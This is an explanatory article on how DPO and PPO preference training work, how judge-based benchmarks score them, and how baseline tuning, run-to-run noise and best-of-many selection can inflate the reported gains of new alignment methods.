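# How baseline tuning decides comparisons of DPO and PPO with new alignment methods

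## How DPO and PPO train a model and how their results are scored

Preference training is a late stage in building the language models behind chatbots. Developers collect judgments about which of two answers is better and adjust the model to produce the better kind more often. Researchers usually compare new methods for this stage with two existing ones, proximal policy optimization (PPO) and direct preference optimization (DPO). PPO is a reinforcement learning algorithm in which the model writes answers, a second model scores them, and training makes high-scoring answers more likely. DPO trains the model directly on the judgments, without a scoring model.

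Papers that propose a new alignment method usually report that it beats DPO, PPO or both. The older method is the baseline, and its score depends on the experimenters' settings, the training data and, for PPO, the quality of the scoring model. If the baseline was set up badly, the new method may account for little of the gain. Readers need to know roughly how the algorithms work and what the scores measure to judge whether this has happened.

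### The shared objective

A language model assigns a probability, π(y|x), to every possible answer y to a prompt x. Before preference training, the model usually goes through supervised fine-tuning (SFT), in which it learns to imitate example answers. A frozen copy of the SFT model, π₀, serves as the reference model, which is used to measure how far the model moves during training. The training data are preference pairs, each consisting of a prompt, a "chosen" answer that the annotator preferred and a "rejected" one. The annotators may be people or another language model, and some datasets use votes on web forums instead.

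DPO and PPO pursue the same goal:

maximize  average of r(x, y)  −  β · KL(π ‖ π₀)

Here r(x, y) is the reward, a numerical score for the answer. The KL divergence is the average of log [π(y|x) / π₀(y|x)] over answers that the trained model produces. It is zero when the two models agree, and it grows as the trained model puts probability on answers that are rare under the reference model. Any reward is an imperfect measure of what people want, so without the penalty a model can learn to produce strange text that happens to score well. The number β sets the strength of the penalty.

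### PPO, step by step

The PPO pipeline took its familiar form in 2022, when Ouyang, Wu and colleagues trained InstructGPT in three stages: SFT, a reward model, then PPO (*Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*). Researchers call this process reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). Labelers preferred the answers of a 1.3-billion-parameter InstructGPT to those of the 175-billion-parameter GPT-3.

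The reward model comes first. It is a language model with its word-predicting output layer swapped for one that produces a single number. Its training rests on the Bradley-Terry model, a statistical model from 1952 that turns two scores into a probability of winning:

P(y⁺ beats y⁻) = σ( r(x, y⁺) − r(x, y⁻) ),  where σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z))

Two answers with equal rewards each win half the time, and an answer whose reward is one point higher wins about 73% of the time. Training minimizes −log σ( r(x, y⁺) − r(x, y⁻) ) over the preference pairs, where y⁺ is the chosen answer and y⁻ is the rejected one.

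Next, the model being trained, called the policy in reinforcement learning, writes its own answers to a batch of prompts. In *Unpacking DPO and PPO*, Ivison, Wang and colleagues (2024) trained 13-billion-parameter models with both algorithms. Their PPO runs used 64 prompts per batch and one answer per prompt, and writing the answers took more than 95% of the training time.

The reward model gives each finished answer a single score. PPO adds that score to the reward for the answer's last token (a token is a word or a piece of one) and subtracts a penalty from the reward for every token. The penalty is the β in the objective, called the KL coefficient in PPO, times log (π/π₀) for that token.

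A single score for a whole answer doesn't show which of its several hundred tokens were responsible for it. PPO therefore trains a value model to estimate, from an unfinished answer, how much reward is still to come. A token's "advantage" is the reward that followed it minus this estimate, so it is positive when the reward was higher than estimated.

The update then raises the probability of tokens with a positive advantage and lowers that of the others. To keep each step small, PPO tracks the ratio of a token's current probability to its probability when the model wrote the answer, and removes the incentive to move that ratio outside a band around 1. With the common clipping range of 0.2, if a token with a positive advantage started at probability 0.10, raising it past 0.12 brings no further gain in the training objective. PPO also trains the value model on the same batch, then repeats the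 cycle with new answers. Hugging Face's *PPO Trainer*, the manual for a widely used open-source implementation, describes separate inputs for the policy, reference, reward and value models.

### DPO and its loss

In *Direct Preference Optimization*, Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023) showed how to pursue the same objective without using a reward model or generating any answers during training. The algebra has three steps, which Lambert writes out line by line in *Direct Alignment Algorithms*, a chapter of an online textbook.

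**Find the best possible model for a given reward.** The KL divergence is itself an average over the model's own answers, so both terms of the objective fit under one average. Dividing by −β turns the problem into minimizing the average of

log [ π(y|x) / ( π₀(y|x) · e^(r(x,y)/β) ) ]

The denominator is the reference model with each answer reweighted by its reward. These weights do not sum to 1, but dividing them by their sum, Z(x), produces a proper probability distribution. The quantity to minimize is then the KL divergence between π and that distribution, apart from a constant that training cannot change. A KL divergence reaches its minimum of zero only when the two distributions match, so the optimum is

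π★(y|x) = π₀(y|x) · e^(r(x,y)/β) / Z(x)

Nobody can compute this in practice, because Z(x) is a sum over every possible answer.

**Solve for the reward.** Taking logarithms and rearranging gives

r(x, y) = β · log [ π★(y|x) / π₀(y|x) ] + β · log Z(x)

Apart from the last term, the reward of an answer is β times the log of the ratio between the answer's probability under the optimal model and its probability under the reference model.

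**Substitute into the Bradley-Terry loss.** That loss contains only the difference between two rewards for the same prompt. Both rewards include the same β · log Z(x), so the uncomputable term cancels. Putting the trainable model π in place of π★ leaves the DPO loss for one preference pair:

L = −log σ( β · [ log π(y⁺|x)/π₀(y⁺|x) − log π(y⁻|x)/π₀(y⁻|x) ] )

Suppose partway through training the log-ratio is +2 for the chosen answer and −1 for the rejected one. The chosen answer is now about 7.4 times as likely as under the reference model, and the rejected one about 0.37 times as likely. The margin is 2 − (−1) = 3. With β = 0.1, the number inside σ is 0.3, σ(0.3) is about 0.574, and the loss is about 0.55. At the start of training both log-ratios are zero and the loss is log 2, or about 0.69, so a large shift in probabilities has reduced the loss only modestly. With β = 1 the same shift would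 reduce it to about 0.05, which is one reason β matters so much to a DPO result.

The loss depends only on the margin, so it can fall even when the chosen answer becomes less likely, as long as the rejected answer loses probability faster. According to Hugging Face's *DPO Trainer*, the manual for the same library's DPO code, the margin typically widens because rejected answers become less likely. The manual also lists more than a dozen alternative losses, many of them from DPO variants such as IPO and SimPO, which still train directly on preference pairs but use a different formula.

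DPO is an offline method that learns from a fixed set of answers, often generated by other models, while PPO learns from answers the model being trained has just generated. In *Lecture 6*, Lambert names several model families from 2025 that still used DPO or a closely related method, including Olmo 3, SmolLM 3 and Nemotron 3, but he regards DPO as a way to get a solid model, not the best one.

### Training through hidden states

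A language model computes long lists of numbers, called hidden states or activations, at each of its layers and uses them to produce output probabilities. DPO and PPO define their losses on the probabilities of answers, and training changes the hidden states in whatever way lowers the loss. A hidden-state alignment method targets the activations directly. It may train the model so that its activations resemble those that accompany preferred answers, or leave the weights unchanged and add a correction to the activations while the model is answering.

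### The scores

Most comparisons of alignment methods use a strong language model as judge. In AlpacaEval 2, the tested model and a fixed opponent, GPT-4 Turbo, both answer 805 instructions. For each instruction, a judge built on GPT-4 Turbo gives the probability that the tested model's answer is better, and the win rate is the average of these probabilities. Some papers also report AlpacaEval 1, an earlier version with a weaker opponent, but scores from the two versions are not comparable. For example, the SFT model that Ivison and colleagues started from scored 78.9% on AlpacaEval 1 and 5.0% on the length-controlled version of AlpacaEval 2.

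AlpacaEval's original win rate rewards long answers. In *Length-Controlled AlpacaEval*, Dubois, Galambosi and colleagues (2024) compared GPT-4 Turbo with its own ordinary answers. Its win rate was 22.9% when the model was asked to be concise and 64.3% when it was asked to be detailed. To correct for length, they fit a logistic regression that predicts the judge's verdict from three terms: which model wrote the answer, how much longer it is than the opponent's, and how hard the instruction is. Setting the length term to zero and averaging the predictions gives the length-controlled win rate. On that measure, the two win rates were 41.9% and 51.6%. The rank correlation with Chatbot Arena, a site where people vote between two anonymous models, rose from 0.94 to 0.98. The correction matters for preference training because the open models that fell furthest in the ranking had gone through RLHF.

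Arena-Hard uses 500 difficult prompts that Li, Chiang and colleagues selected from 200,000 Chatbot Arena queries in *From Crowdsourced Data to High-Quality Benchmarks* (2024). A judge compares each answer with one from an older GPT-4 on a five-point scale, then repeats the comparison with the order swapped. Li and colleagues also measured how often a benchmark separates two models, meaning that their 95% confidence intervals do not overlap. Among twenty leading models of varied origin, Arena-Hard separated 87.4% of pairs, length-controlled AlpacaEval 83.2% and MT-Bench 22.6%. Two copies of one model that differ only in their preference training are likely to have closer scores and be harder to separate.

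MT-Bench, the smallest of the three, has 80 two-turn questions, ten in each of eight categories such as writing, math and coding. Zheng, Chiang and colleagues introduced it in *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge with MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena* (2023). Papers usually report the average grade from a judge model on a scale from 1 to 10. Zheng and colleagues found that GPT-4's verdicts matched human preferences more than 80% of the time, about as often as people agreed with each other. But when they gave GPT-4 pairs of very similar answers and swapped the order, its verdict stayed the same in only 65% of cases.

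Tests with fixed answers can be scored without a judge. The most common one in this literature is GSM8K, a set of 8,500 grade-school math problems that Cobbe, Kosaraju and colleagues introduced in *Training Verifiers to Solve Math Word Problems* (2021). *Holistic Evaluation of Language Models* (2022) reprints one problem in which a girl sells 48 clips in April and half as many in May, and the correct total is 72. Ivison and colleagues took the last number in each response as the answer. A judge's preference for longer responses can't affect this kind of score, but the test covers only one narrow skill. When Ivison and colleagues ran PPO for three passes over the prompts, the judged AlpacaEval 2 score kept improving while the GSM8K score peaked after the first pass, so the best stopping point for a baseline depends on the test.

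### The settings each method needs

The table gives the main choices and the values that Ivison and colleagues settled on for their 13-billion-parameter models.

| Choice | DPO | PPO |
|---|---|---|
| Pull toward the reference model | β = 0.01 | KL coefficient = 0.05 |
| Learning rate (size of each weight update) | 5 × 10⁻⁷ | 1 × 10⁻⁶ |
| Passes over the data | 3 | 1 over the prompts, 1 over each batch of answers |
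| Reward model | none | its size and data; learning rate 1 × 10⁻⁵, 1 pass, batches of 512 |
| Writing answers | none | 1 per prompt, sampling temperature 0.7, at most 1,024 tokens |
| Value model | none | starts as a copy of the reward model; loss weight 0.1 |
| Spreading reward over tokens | none | discount 1.0, smoothing parameter 0.95 |
| Limit on each update | none | clipping range 0.2 |
| Answers cut off at the length limit | none | large negative reward, such as −10 |

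Both methods also need a batch size, a maximum length and a learning rate schedule. The full list of PPO settings in *Unpacking DPO and PPO* has 21 rows, and the code contains further choices, such as whether to rescale the rewards.

Even DPO's few settings can be chosen badly. Rafailov and colleagues used β = 0.1 by default, ten times the value in the table, and Lambert recalls that it took the field some months after DPO's release to find suitable data and settings, especially surprisingly low learning rates. Still, a DPO user can try three values of β with three learning rates in nine runs, while trying every combination of three values for each of ten PPO settings would take 59,049. Each PPO run also takes longer. On about 60,000 preference pairs, Ivison and colleagues needed nine hours for DPO and three days for PPO, plus roughly ten hours to train PPO's reward model. They tried four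 KL coefficients and a few batch sizes and training lengths in pilot runs, and took several of the remaining choices from earlier implementations.

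## When a gap over a baseline is evidence for the new method

A results table that puts a new method, A, a few points above a baseline, B, seems to settle which is better. The conclusion rests on more than the two scores:

1. A scored higher than B.
2. Both methods ran with settings near their best.
3. Both started from the same model, trained on the same data and went through the same evaluation.
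4. The gap is larger than the chance differences between runs.
5. So A is the better method, at least for this model, data and evaluation.

A careful paper describes the model, data and evaluation, and repeated runs show how much the scores vary by chance. Whether the baseline was well tuned is hardest to check, because nobody knows the best score a method could reach, and even a search that finds good settings can't rule out better ones.

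Patterson, Neumann and colleagues (2023) point out in *Empirical Design in Reinforcement Learning* that one working setting is enough to show that a new algorithm solves a problem, while showing that an older algorithm fails at it takes a wide search, because other settings might have helped. A fair comparison therefore needs more experimental time on the baseline than on the new method. In practice, researchers have spent months adjusting their own algorithm and know the baseline much less well, a bias that Patterson and colleagues call the designer's curse.

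A new method can look better than a baseline because the baseline was poorly tuned. In one example, a supposedly new algorithm looked much better than DQN, a well-known reinforcement learning algorithm, on Lunar Lander, a simulated task in which a program learns to land a spacecraft. But DQN was running with default settings chosen for a different task, and retuning it for Lunar Lander greatly improved its performance.

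### The parts of a reported gap

Let A* be the highest average score that method A could reach with any setting, for a fixed starting model, dataset and evaluation, and let B* be the same for the baseline. The reported gap is then a sum of four differences:

gap = (A* − B*) + (s_B − s_A) + (p_A − p_B) + (e_A − e_B)

The tuning shortfall, s, is the number of points a method loses because its settings are not optimal. The pipeline term, p, covers points gained from anything outside the method, such as cleaner preference pairs or a better SFT model. The noise, e, is random variation from a particular training run and evaluation. Only A* − B* measures a difference between the methods.

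In the invented example below, the scores are win rates in percent. The developers tried a dozen settings for A and ran B with a library's defaults. They also trained A on preference pairs ranked by a stronger reward model, and A got a lucky run.

| | New method A | Baseline B | Contribution to the gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best attainable score | 30.0 | 30.0 | 0.0 |
| Tuning shortfall | −0.5 | −2.5 | +2.0 |
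| Pipeline advantage | +1.2 | 0.0 | +1.2 |
| Noise | +0.5 | −0.3 | +0.8 |
| Reported score | 31.2 | 27.2 | +4.0 |

None of the 4-point gap comes from the method. Averaging over many runs would remove the noise and leave 3.2 points, and training B on A's data would reduce the gap to 2.0. Those 2 points would remain however many times the runs were repeated, and their error bars could be very small. Only a search over B's settings would show that they come from tuning.

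The best β for one dataset may not be the best for another, so a change of data requires a new search over β. The reported gap can also understate the new method's advantage if that method is less well tuned than the baseline.

To account for noise, Patterson and colleagues recommend a confidence interval around the difference between two methods instead of a separate interval for each. Separate intervals can overlap even when the difference is clearly above zero. In preference training, both models can answer the same test prompts, and subtracting their scores prompt by prompt removes the variation caused by some prompts being harder for both. A paper with several baselines also needs a stricter threshold, because each extra comparison is another chance for a method to win by luck. With five comparisons, the usual correction divides the accepted error rate by five.

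### Four meanings of a fair baseline

Researchers who call a comparison fair may mean that they copied each baseline's default settings, gave every method identical settings, tuned each method the same amount, or used the best known recipe for the baseline. These standards can give different results.

Copied default settings were chosen for particular models and data, and may not suit any others. In *Pre-DPO*, Pan, Shen and colleagues (2025) tuned DPO and SimPO on four starting models and showed how much the best settings can vary. SimPO is a DPO variant that drops the reference model, averages log-probabilities over the length of the answer and requires the chosen answer to beat the rejected one by a target margin, γ.

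They first held the learning rate at 6 × 10⁻⁷ and tried seven values of β for DPO, from 0.005 to 1.0. For SimPO they tried two values of β and six of γ. They then tried four more learning rates, from 3 × 10⁻⁷ to 1 × 10⁻⁶, with the two best settings for each method. The table gives the winning DPO settings and the length-controlled win rates on AlpacaEval 2.

| Starting model | Best β for DPO | Best learning rate for DPO | DPO win rate | SimPO win rate |
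|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 3B, base | 0.005 | 1 × 10⁻⁶ | 10.5% | 13.1% |
| Llama 3.2 3B, instruct | 0.05 | 6 × 10⁻⁷ | 36.3% | 33.8% |
| Qwen2.5 7B, base | 0.005 | 8 × 10⁻⁷ | 24.8% | 34.7% |
| Qwen2.5 7B, instruct | 0.01 | 5 × 10⁻⁷ | 52.2% | 51.7% |

The search included β = 0.1, the default in the original DPO paper, but that value was not the best for any of the four models. The ranking of the two methods also depended on the starting model. SimPO led by almost 10 points on the Qwen base model and trailed by 2.5 on the Llama instruct model. Pan and colleagues suggest that this difference comes from the preference data. For the instruct models, they built preference pairs from the model's own answers, and the chosen and rejected answers were closer in length, which leaves less for SimPO's length averaging to correct.

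Either method might have scored higher with a wider search than this one. For both base models, the best β was 0.005, the smallest value tried, and Patterson and colleagues advise widening the range whenever the best value is at its edge. SimPO's best β in all four cases was 2.5, the larger of only two candidates.

A learning rate that suits one loss can be wrong for another, so giving every method the same settings is not necessarily neutral. Dutulescu, Ruseti and colleagues (2026) ran into this problem in *GAW-PO* when they compared their DPO variant with seven baselines. DPO lowers the probability of every token in a rejected answer, including correct ones. Before training, GAW-PO estimates which rejected tokens pull the model's weights in the same direction as the chosen answers do, and it penalizes those tokens less.

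Five of the seven baselines, including DPO, used a learning rate of 2 × 10⁻⁶. Dutulescu and colleagues raised SimPO to this shared rate because the model did not learn at SimPO's official rate of 1 × 10⁻⁶. They ran KTO, a variant that learns from single answers marked good or bad, at 1 × 10⁻⁶ because higher rates degraded its training. No single learning rate would have been fair to both SimPO and KTO, and a shared β would make even less sense. SimPO used β = 10 and DPO used 0.1 because SimPO's per-token averages are much smaller than DPO's sums over whole answers.

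GAW-PO used a learning rate of 1 × 10⁻⁵, five times DPO's. Averaged over three runs and 11 benchmarks of mathematics, reasoning, coding and question answering, it scored 41.99 and DPO scored 41.02. If the benchmarks vary independently, the published standard deviations imply a standard error of about 0.2 points on the gap, so chance is unlikely to explain the 0.97-point difference. DPO might still have closed the gap at a different learning rate.

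In a second experiment, Dutulescu and colleagues trained both DPO and GAW-PO at a learning rate of 1 × 10⁻⁵ with seven values of β. At larger values, the two behaved similarly, which suggests that the learning rate contributed to the headline gap. DPO did best at around β = 0.02 and deteriorated sharply below that. GAW-PO kept improving as β fell and reached 47.82 at β = 0.002, higher than DPO scored at any of the seven values.

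This is stronger evidence than the main comparison because it uses the best β for DPO. But DPO was trained at only one learning rate. Ivison and colleagues paired β = 0.01 with a rate twenty times lower, and DPO might have stayed stable at small β if its learning rate had been lower here too.

Dutulescu and colleagues also tested whether it matters which tokens receive the lighter penalty. When every rejected token got the same reduced weight, the model scored 45.73 at β = 0.002, where ordinary DPO had lost almost all its performance, so a uniform reduction accounts for most of the recovery. Choosing the tokens individually added 2.09 points, and more than half of that came from a single coding benchmark.

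**Equal tuning budgets.** Experimenters tune each method separately but give each the same limited search. Patterson and colleagues treat trying an equal number of configurations for each method as the minimum. For example, if one algorithm has one setting to tune and another has two, trying six values for the first algorithm matches trying a three-by-two grid for the second.

The rule is harder to apply when the methods differ in training time or complexity. Nine configurations are a reasonable search for DPO but cover very little of the search space for PPO, which has many more hyperparameters. Matching hours instead of configurations puts PPO at a greater disadvantage. By Ivison and colleagues' timings, nine DPO runs take 81 hours, which is about enough time to train one reward model and complete one PPO run.

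A method with several stages raises a similar difficulty. Pan and colleagues' Pre-DPO trains a model with DPO or SimPO, then trains the original model again with DPO, using the first result as the reference model. This raised the length-controlled win rate by an average of 2.5 points over the first-stage method alone. It also used twice as much training, and the second stage had its own hyperparameter search in addition to the first stage's.

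Pan and colleagues checked whether extra training explained Pre-DPO's gain by running ordinary DPO for two passes over the data. This scored 11.0% on the Llama base model, against 12.5% for Pre-DPO, and 35.2% on the instruct model, against 39.3%. The check matches the amount of training but not the amount of hyperparameter search, since they report no new search for the two-pass runs.

A baseline's **best known recipe** is the best full set of choices that its developers or later users have found through their own searches. These people wanted the method to succeed, so using their recipe makes the designer's curse work in the baseline's favor. Patterson and colleagues therefore advise testing on tasks where the baseline has already done well in earlier work, using the settings from that work.

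Training recipes transfer well only between similar setups. Dutulescu and colleagues took their batch size, schedule and number of passes from the recipe for Olmo 3's own DPO stage. They used the same starting model and 80% of the same data, so they had good reason to expect those choices to carry over. SimPO's official learning rate, which came from other models, failed.

A claim that method A can reach higher quality than method B should be tested against a tuned baseline. A baseline is tuned if someone has searched for its best settings on the same model, data and evaluation as the new method, with a comparable budget. A known recipe is a good starting point for that search. By this definition, the DPO runs in *Pre-DPO* are a tuned baseline for SimPO. The DPO run behind GAW-PO's 0.97-point lead is not, because its β came from earlier work, although the later sweep over β partly tunes it.

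### Picking the best of several runs

Searching has a side effect that can create a gap of its own. Suppose an experimenter tries nine settings that are all equally good. Their scores will still differ by chance, and the highest one is likely to be a lucky run. In general, the expected maximum of several noisy scores is at least as high as the maximum of their true averages:

E[ max over h of G_h ]  ≥  max over h of E[ G_h ]

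G_h is the measured score of setting h. If the settings are equally good and the noise is independent and normally distributed, the inflation depends only on the number of runs and the standard deviation of their scores.

| Runs to choose from | Expected inflation, in standard deviations |
|---|---|
| 1 | 0 |
| 3 | 0.85 |
| 9 | 1.49 |
| 20 | 1.87 |
| 50 | 2.25 |

If scores vary between runs with a standard deviation of 1 point, reporting the best of nine runs for A and a single run for B produces an average gap of about 1.5 points between equally good methods. Searching for A's best settings legitimately reduces its tuning shortfall, but it also makes the noise in A's reported score positive on average.

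Inflation is smaller when the settings differ in quality, because fewer of them have a chance of scoring highest. It also largely cancels if both methods are tuned with similar searches. Expected inflation would differ by only about 0.13 standard deviations between the 15 configurations that Pan and colleagues tried for DPO and the roughly 20 for SimPO.

The common remedy is to choose a setting, retrain with new random seeds and report only the new runs. Patterson and colleagues consider this a reasonable starting point. It gives an unbiased estimate for the chosen setting, but if the search missed the best setting, the method can score higher than reported.

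They also propose a more thorough procedure. The experimenter runs every setting several times, draws random samples from those runs, picks the best-scoring setting in each sample, and reports the average and spread of those settings' scores. Ten runs per setting is feasible for small simulated tasks, but usually not for PPO on a language model.

If the experimenter chose the setting by its score on AlpacaEval 2's 805 instructions, the setting may just happen to suit those instructions, and retraining with new seeds will not change that. Pan and colleagues, for example, name no separate validation set for their search.

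Zhang, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Reliable LLM Evaluation*, study this problem, which they call the winner's curse, for searches over prompts and program configurations. In one simulation, they gave two systems candidates of identical quality and scored each candidate on 500 questions. Reporting the best of three candidates overstated the true score by 1.5 points, and the best of 50 by 4.0 points. A system with 50 candidates appeared to beat an equally good system with three in 94% of trials.

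The proposed method, SIREN, starts after the search has finished. The experimenter freezes the list of remaining candidates and takes a set of questions that the search never used. The experimenter uses a random half of those questions to weight the candidates, giving better ones more weight, and the other half to compute the score. After repeating this with ten random splits, the experimenter averages the results and computes a confidence interval that accounts for uncertainty in both the selection and the score. In the simulation, SIREN kept the error to 0.4 points or less.

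The evidence from real models is weaker than it first appears. Zhang and colleagues tested eleven open models on mathematics and law questions, and the winner scored on average 1.0 to 3.1 points above their reference value. But that reference is a weighted average of the candidates' scores, and the weights are nearly even, since a candidate that scores five percentage points higher gets only about 5% more weight. Much of the gap is therefore the difference between the best candidate and a typical one.

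The average error on fresh data, with each way of reporting compared with its own target, was 0.22 points for the winner's score and 0.24 for SIREN. The simulation shows how bad the problem can get when candidates are equally good, but ordinary searches may suffer much less. For preference training, a simple version of the same precaution is to choose β and the learning rate on one set of prompts and report scores on another.

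### When full tuning costs too much

Few groups have the resources to tune every baseline thoroughly, and many users run a library's default settings. A comparison at those settings is arguably the realistic one.

Patterson and colleagues accept that comparing two code packages at their defaults can help someone decide which to install, but it compares the packages and not the algorithms inside them. If package A wins, a user who keeps the defaults may do better with it. The result doesn't show which method would score higher after tuning, since A may have won only because its defaults are more up to date.

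Ease of tuning is a real advantage, but claims of it need evidence too, ideally scores across a range of settings and starting models. In GAW-PO's sweep, the method worked well over a hundredfold range of β, while DPO worked well only in a narrow part of that range. This difference matters to users who can't search for the best value.

The argument that tuning the baseline takes too much compute also applies less to DPO than to PPO. Dutulescu and colleagues needed about 40 GPU-hours for one training run, so a nine-run search for DPO would have taken about 360 GPU-hours. Their sweep of seven β values for two methods took at least 560. How much such a search improves DPO's results depends on how sensitive DPO is to each setting.

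When a group can't search both methods' settings equally, it can handicap its own method. Patterson and colleagues suggest doing this by, for example, giving the new algorithm a smaller network. In preference training, the group could search DPO's settings but run the new method with the first reasonable guess. If the new method still wins, its developers won't know how large the advantage would be under equal conditions, but poor tuning of the baseline becomes a much less likely explanation.

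## How learning rate and beta change DPO's results

Most of DPO's gain from a hyperparameter search comes from two settings, the learning rate and β. Experimenters have to search them together because β can change the size of the weight updates as well as how strongly the model is kept close to the reference model. How much β changes the update size depends on the optimizer, the rule that turns gradients into weight updates.

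### How β enters the gradient

If m is the margin inside the DPO loss, the loss for one preference pair is −log σ(βm). The derivative of −log σ(z) is −σ(−z), so the chain rule gives

dL/dm = −β · σ(−βm)

The reference model never changes, so m moves only through the probabilities of the model in training. The gradient with respect to that model's weights is therefore

∇L = −β · σ(−βm) · [ ∇log π(y⁺|x) − ∇log π(y⁻|x) ]

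The bracket gives the direction that makes the chosen answer more likely and the rejected one less likely, and the factor β · σ(−βm) sets the strength of the push. β acts only through this factor, since DPO has no explicit penalty like the one PPO's KL coefficient multiplies.

At the start of training, the margin m is zero and σ(0) is 0.5, so the push is β/2. As m grows, σ(−βm) shrinks and the push weakens. When βm reaches log 9, or about 2.2, σ(βm) is 0.9 and the push is a fifth of its initial strength.

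| β | Push at the start | Margin at which σ(βm) = 0.9 | Push at that margin |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 0.005 | 220 | 0.001 |
| 0.1 | 0.05 | 22 | 0.01 |
| 1 | 0.5 | 2.2 | 0.1 |

Lowering β from 0.1 to 0.01 makes DPO's initial gradient ten times smaller, but the margin must grow ten times larger before the gradient fades. Beyond a margin of about 31, the smaller β gives the larger gradient.

These margins are less extreme than they look, because log-probabilities add up over every token. If both answers are 300 tokens long and contribute equally to the margin, a margin of 22 means the probability of a typical token has changed by about 4%. A margin of 220 means the probability of a typical token in the chosen answer has changed by roughly 44%.

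### Plain gradient descent

Plain gradient descent subtracts the gradient times the learning rate, η, from the weights, so the first update is proportional to η · β/2. Lowering β from 0.1 to 0.01 without changing the learning rate also makes the first update ten times smaller.

Kruzhilov (2026) tested the implications of this in *Disentangling Optimization Scale from Preference Scale in DPO*. The main runs trained a 4-billion-parameter Qwen3 model using plain gradient descent and LoRA, which trains small added matrices instead of all the model's weights. They used five random seeds per setting. The average size of the first gradient was proportional to β to within about 2% as β varied over a twentyfold range.

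In these runs, the trained model's distance from the reference model first rose and then fell as β increased. With a very small β the model barely moved, contrary to the usual reading that a smaller β weakens the pull toward the reference model and lets the trained model move further away. The KL divergence from the reference model reached 0.83 per token at β = 0.002 but only 0.54 at β = 0.01.

Kruzhilov explains this with a simple stopping rule. Training effectively ends once the push falls below a small number τ, which stands for gradient noise, the decaying learning rate and the limited number of steps. Setting β · σ(−βm) equal to τ and solving for the margin gives

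m★ = (1/β) · log( β/τ − 1 ),  for β > 2τ

If β is below 2τ, the push is too weak from the start to move the model. Kruzhilov calls this range the dead zone. The final margin is largest at β ≈ 4.6τ and shrinks at higher β. In these runs τ was about 0.0006, so the dead zone ends near β = 0.0012 and the margin peaks near β = 0.0028. Kruzhilov fitted τ to the same sweep, so the formula describes the shape of the curve but does not predict where the peak would be for another model or learning rate.

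Kruzhilov's remedy is to divide the loss by β and subtract a constant:

L′ = (1/β) · log[ (1 + e^(−βm)) / 2 ]

The derivative of this loss with respect to m is −σ(−βm), so its initial size is 0.5 for any β, and β only controls when it shrinks. The new loss has the same optimum as DPO, and if the experimenter also multiplies the learning rate by β, plain gradient descent makes the same updates as it does with DPO. In eight paired runs, Kruzhilov found no statistically significant difference on AlpacaEval 2 or on IFEval, which tests whether a model follows instructions that a program can check. The new loss lets experimenters tune the learning rate and β separately, but Kruzhilov does not claim that it beats a retuned DPO.

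### What changes under Adam

DPO experiments commonly use Adam or its variant AdamW instead of plain gradient descent. Adam keeps a running average of each weight's gradient and divides it by the root of a running average of the squared gradient. If h is the gradient without its leading factor of β, the step is

η · avg(h) / ( √avg(h²) + ε/β )

The leading β cancels everywhere except next to ε, a tiny constant that prevents division by zero. With ε at its usual 10⁻⁸, Kruzhilov estimates that this term halves the first steps when β is about 6.5 × 10⁻⁷ in one setup and 1.1 × 10⁻⁵ in another. The term has little effect at the usual β values of 0.01 to 0.2, so the dead zone is unlikely to explain a weak DPO baseline trained with Adam and a β in that range.

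The other part of the push, σ(−βm), doesn't fully cancel, because it differs between pairs and changes as their margins grow. A smaller β keeps more pairs contributing to the update for longer, so at a fixed learning rate under Adam it should usually let the model move further from the reference, which matches the usual reading of β. The learning rate determines how quickly the margins reach the point where the push fades, so the best learning rate for one β may be wrong for another.

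With either optimizer, loss values from runs with different β are not comparable. The loss depends only on the product of β and the margin, so a run with half the β and twice the margin has the same loss. Kruzhilov trained one model with β = 0.01 and a learning rate of 10⁻³, and another with β = 0.02 and half that learning rate. Their validation losses were nearly identical, but their KL divergences differed by a factor of about three. Their length-controlled win rates on AlpacaEval 2, judged by a 14-billion-parameter Qwen model, differed by about 14 points.

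### The gap between good and bad settings

In *The Shape of the DPO Hyperparameter Landscape*, Mahadik, Golebiowski and colleagues (2026) measured how much learning rate and β affect DPO's results with AdamW and the ordinary DPO loss. They trained 142 combinations of model, dataset, learning rate and β. They used five sizes of Qwen3, from 0.6 to 14 billion parameters, and three Llama models between 1 and 8 billion.

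Most runs made one pass over about 259,000 preference pairs from Dolci-Instruct-DPO, the dataset behind one of the Olmo 3 models. *Sycophantic Agreement Transfers with Neutral Data via Contrastive Preference Optimization* (Blank, Ying and colleagues, 2026) reports that nearly half of the pairs combine an answer from the 32-billion-parameter Qwen3 with one from the 0.6-billion-parameter version. For most of the others, GPT-4.1 chose the preferred and rejected answers from those written by a pool of 23 open models.

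Mahadik and colleagues tried the same nine configurations on every model, combining learning rates of 1, 2 and 4 × 10⁻⁶ with β values of 0.01, 0.02 and 0.04. They then extended the Qwen3 grids on Dolci where the results looked promising, which gave 10 configurations for each of the two smallest models, 18 for the 4-billion-parameter model, 15 for the 8-billion and 17 for the 14-billion.

One of their scores was an Elo rating from comparisons with a pool of other models. On this scale, a 400-point lead means odds of ten to one in a direct comparison. At 4 billion parameters, the best and worst configurations were about 295 points apart, so the best would win about 84.5% of comparisons between them. DPO scored 176 points above the SFT model, which corresponds to a win rate of 73.3%. The worst configurations scored below the SFT model they started from. If the 176 points refer to the best configuration,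 the worst was about 119 points below the SFT model.

The 295-point spread comes from learning rates between 1 × 10⁻⁶ and 8 × 10⁻⁶ and β between 0.01 and 0.08. None of these values looks unreasonable, so a competent experimenter could choose a bad setting without knowing it. A DPO baseline with such a setting could lose to a new method that doesn't improve on SFT.

Each configuration was trained with only one seed. Noise therefore somewhat exaggerates the gap between the highest and lowest scores, and configurations with similar scores could easily change order in a repeat. But noise alone is unlikely to explain a gap larger than the whole benefit of DPO.

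### Which score to tune on

The cheapest guide to a good setting is the DPO loss on held-out preference pairs. To test it, Mahadik and colleagues computed how much a choice gives up relative to the best available one:

regret = (best score − chosen score) / (best score − worst score)

A regret of 0 means the choice was the best in the grid, and 1 means it was the worst. The scores are averages over groups of benchmarks, with each benchmark rescaled to the same mean and spread. The chat group contains the Elo rating, Arena-Hard, MT-Bench and length-controlled AlpacaEval 2. The static group contains seven tests with fixed scoring rules, including GSM8K, IFEval and several multiple-choice tests.

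Choosing the configuration with the lowest validation loss gave an average regret of 0.62 on the chat group and 0.50 on the static group. At 0.6 billion parameters, the configuration chosen this way performed worst on the chat group.

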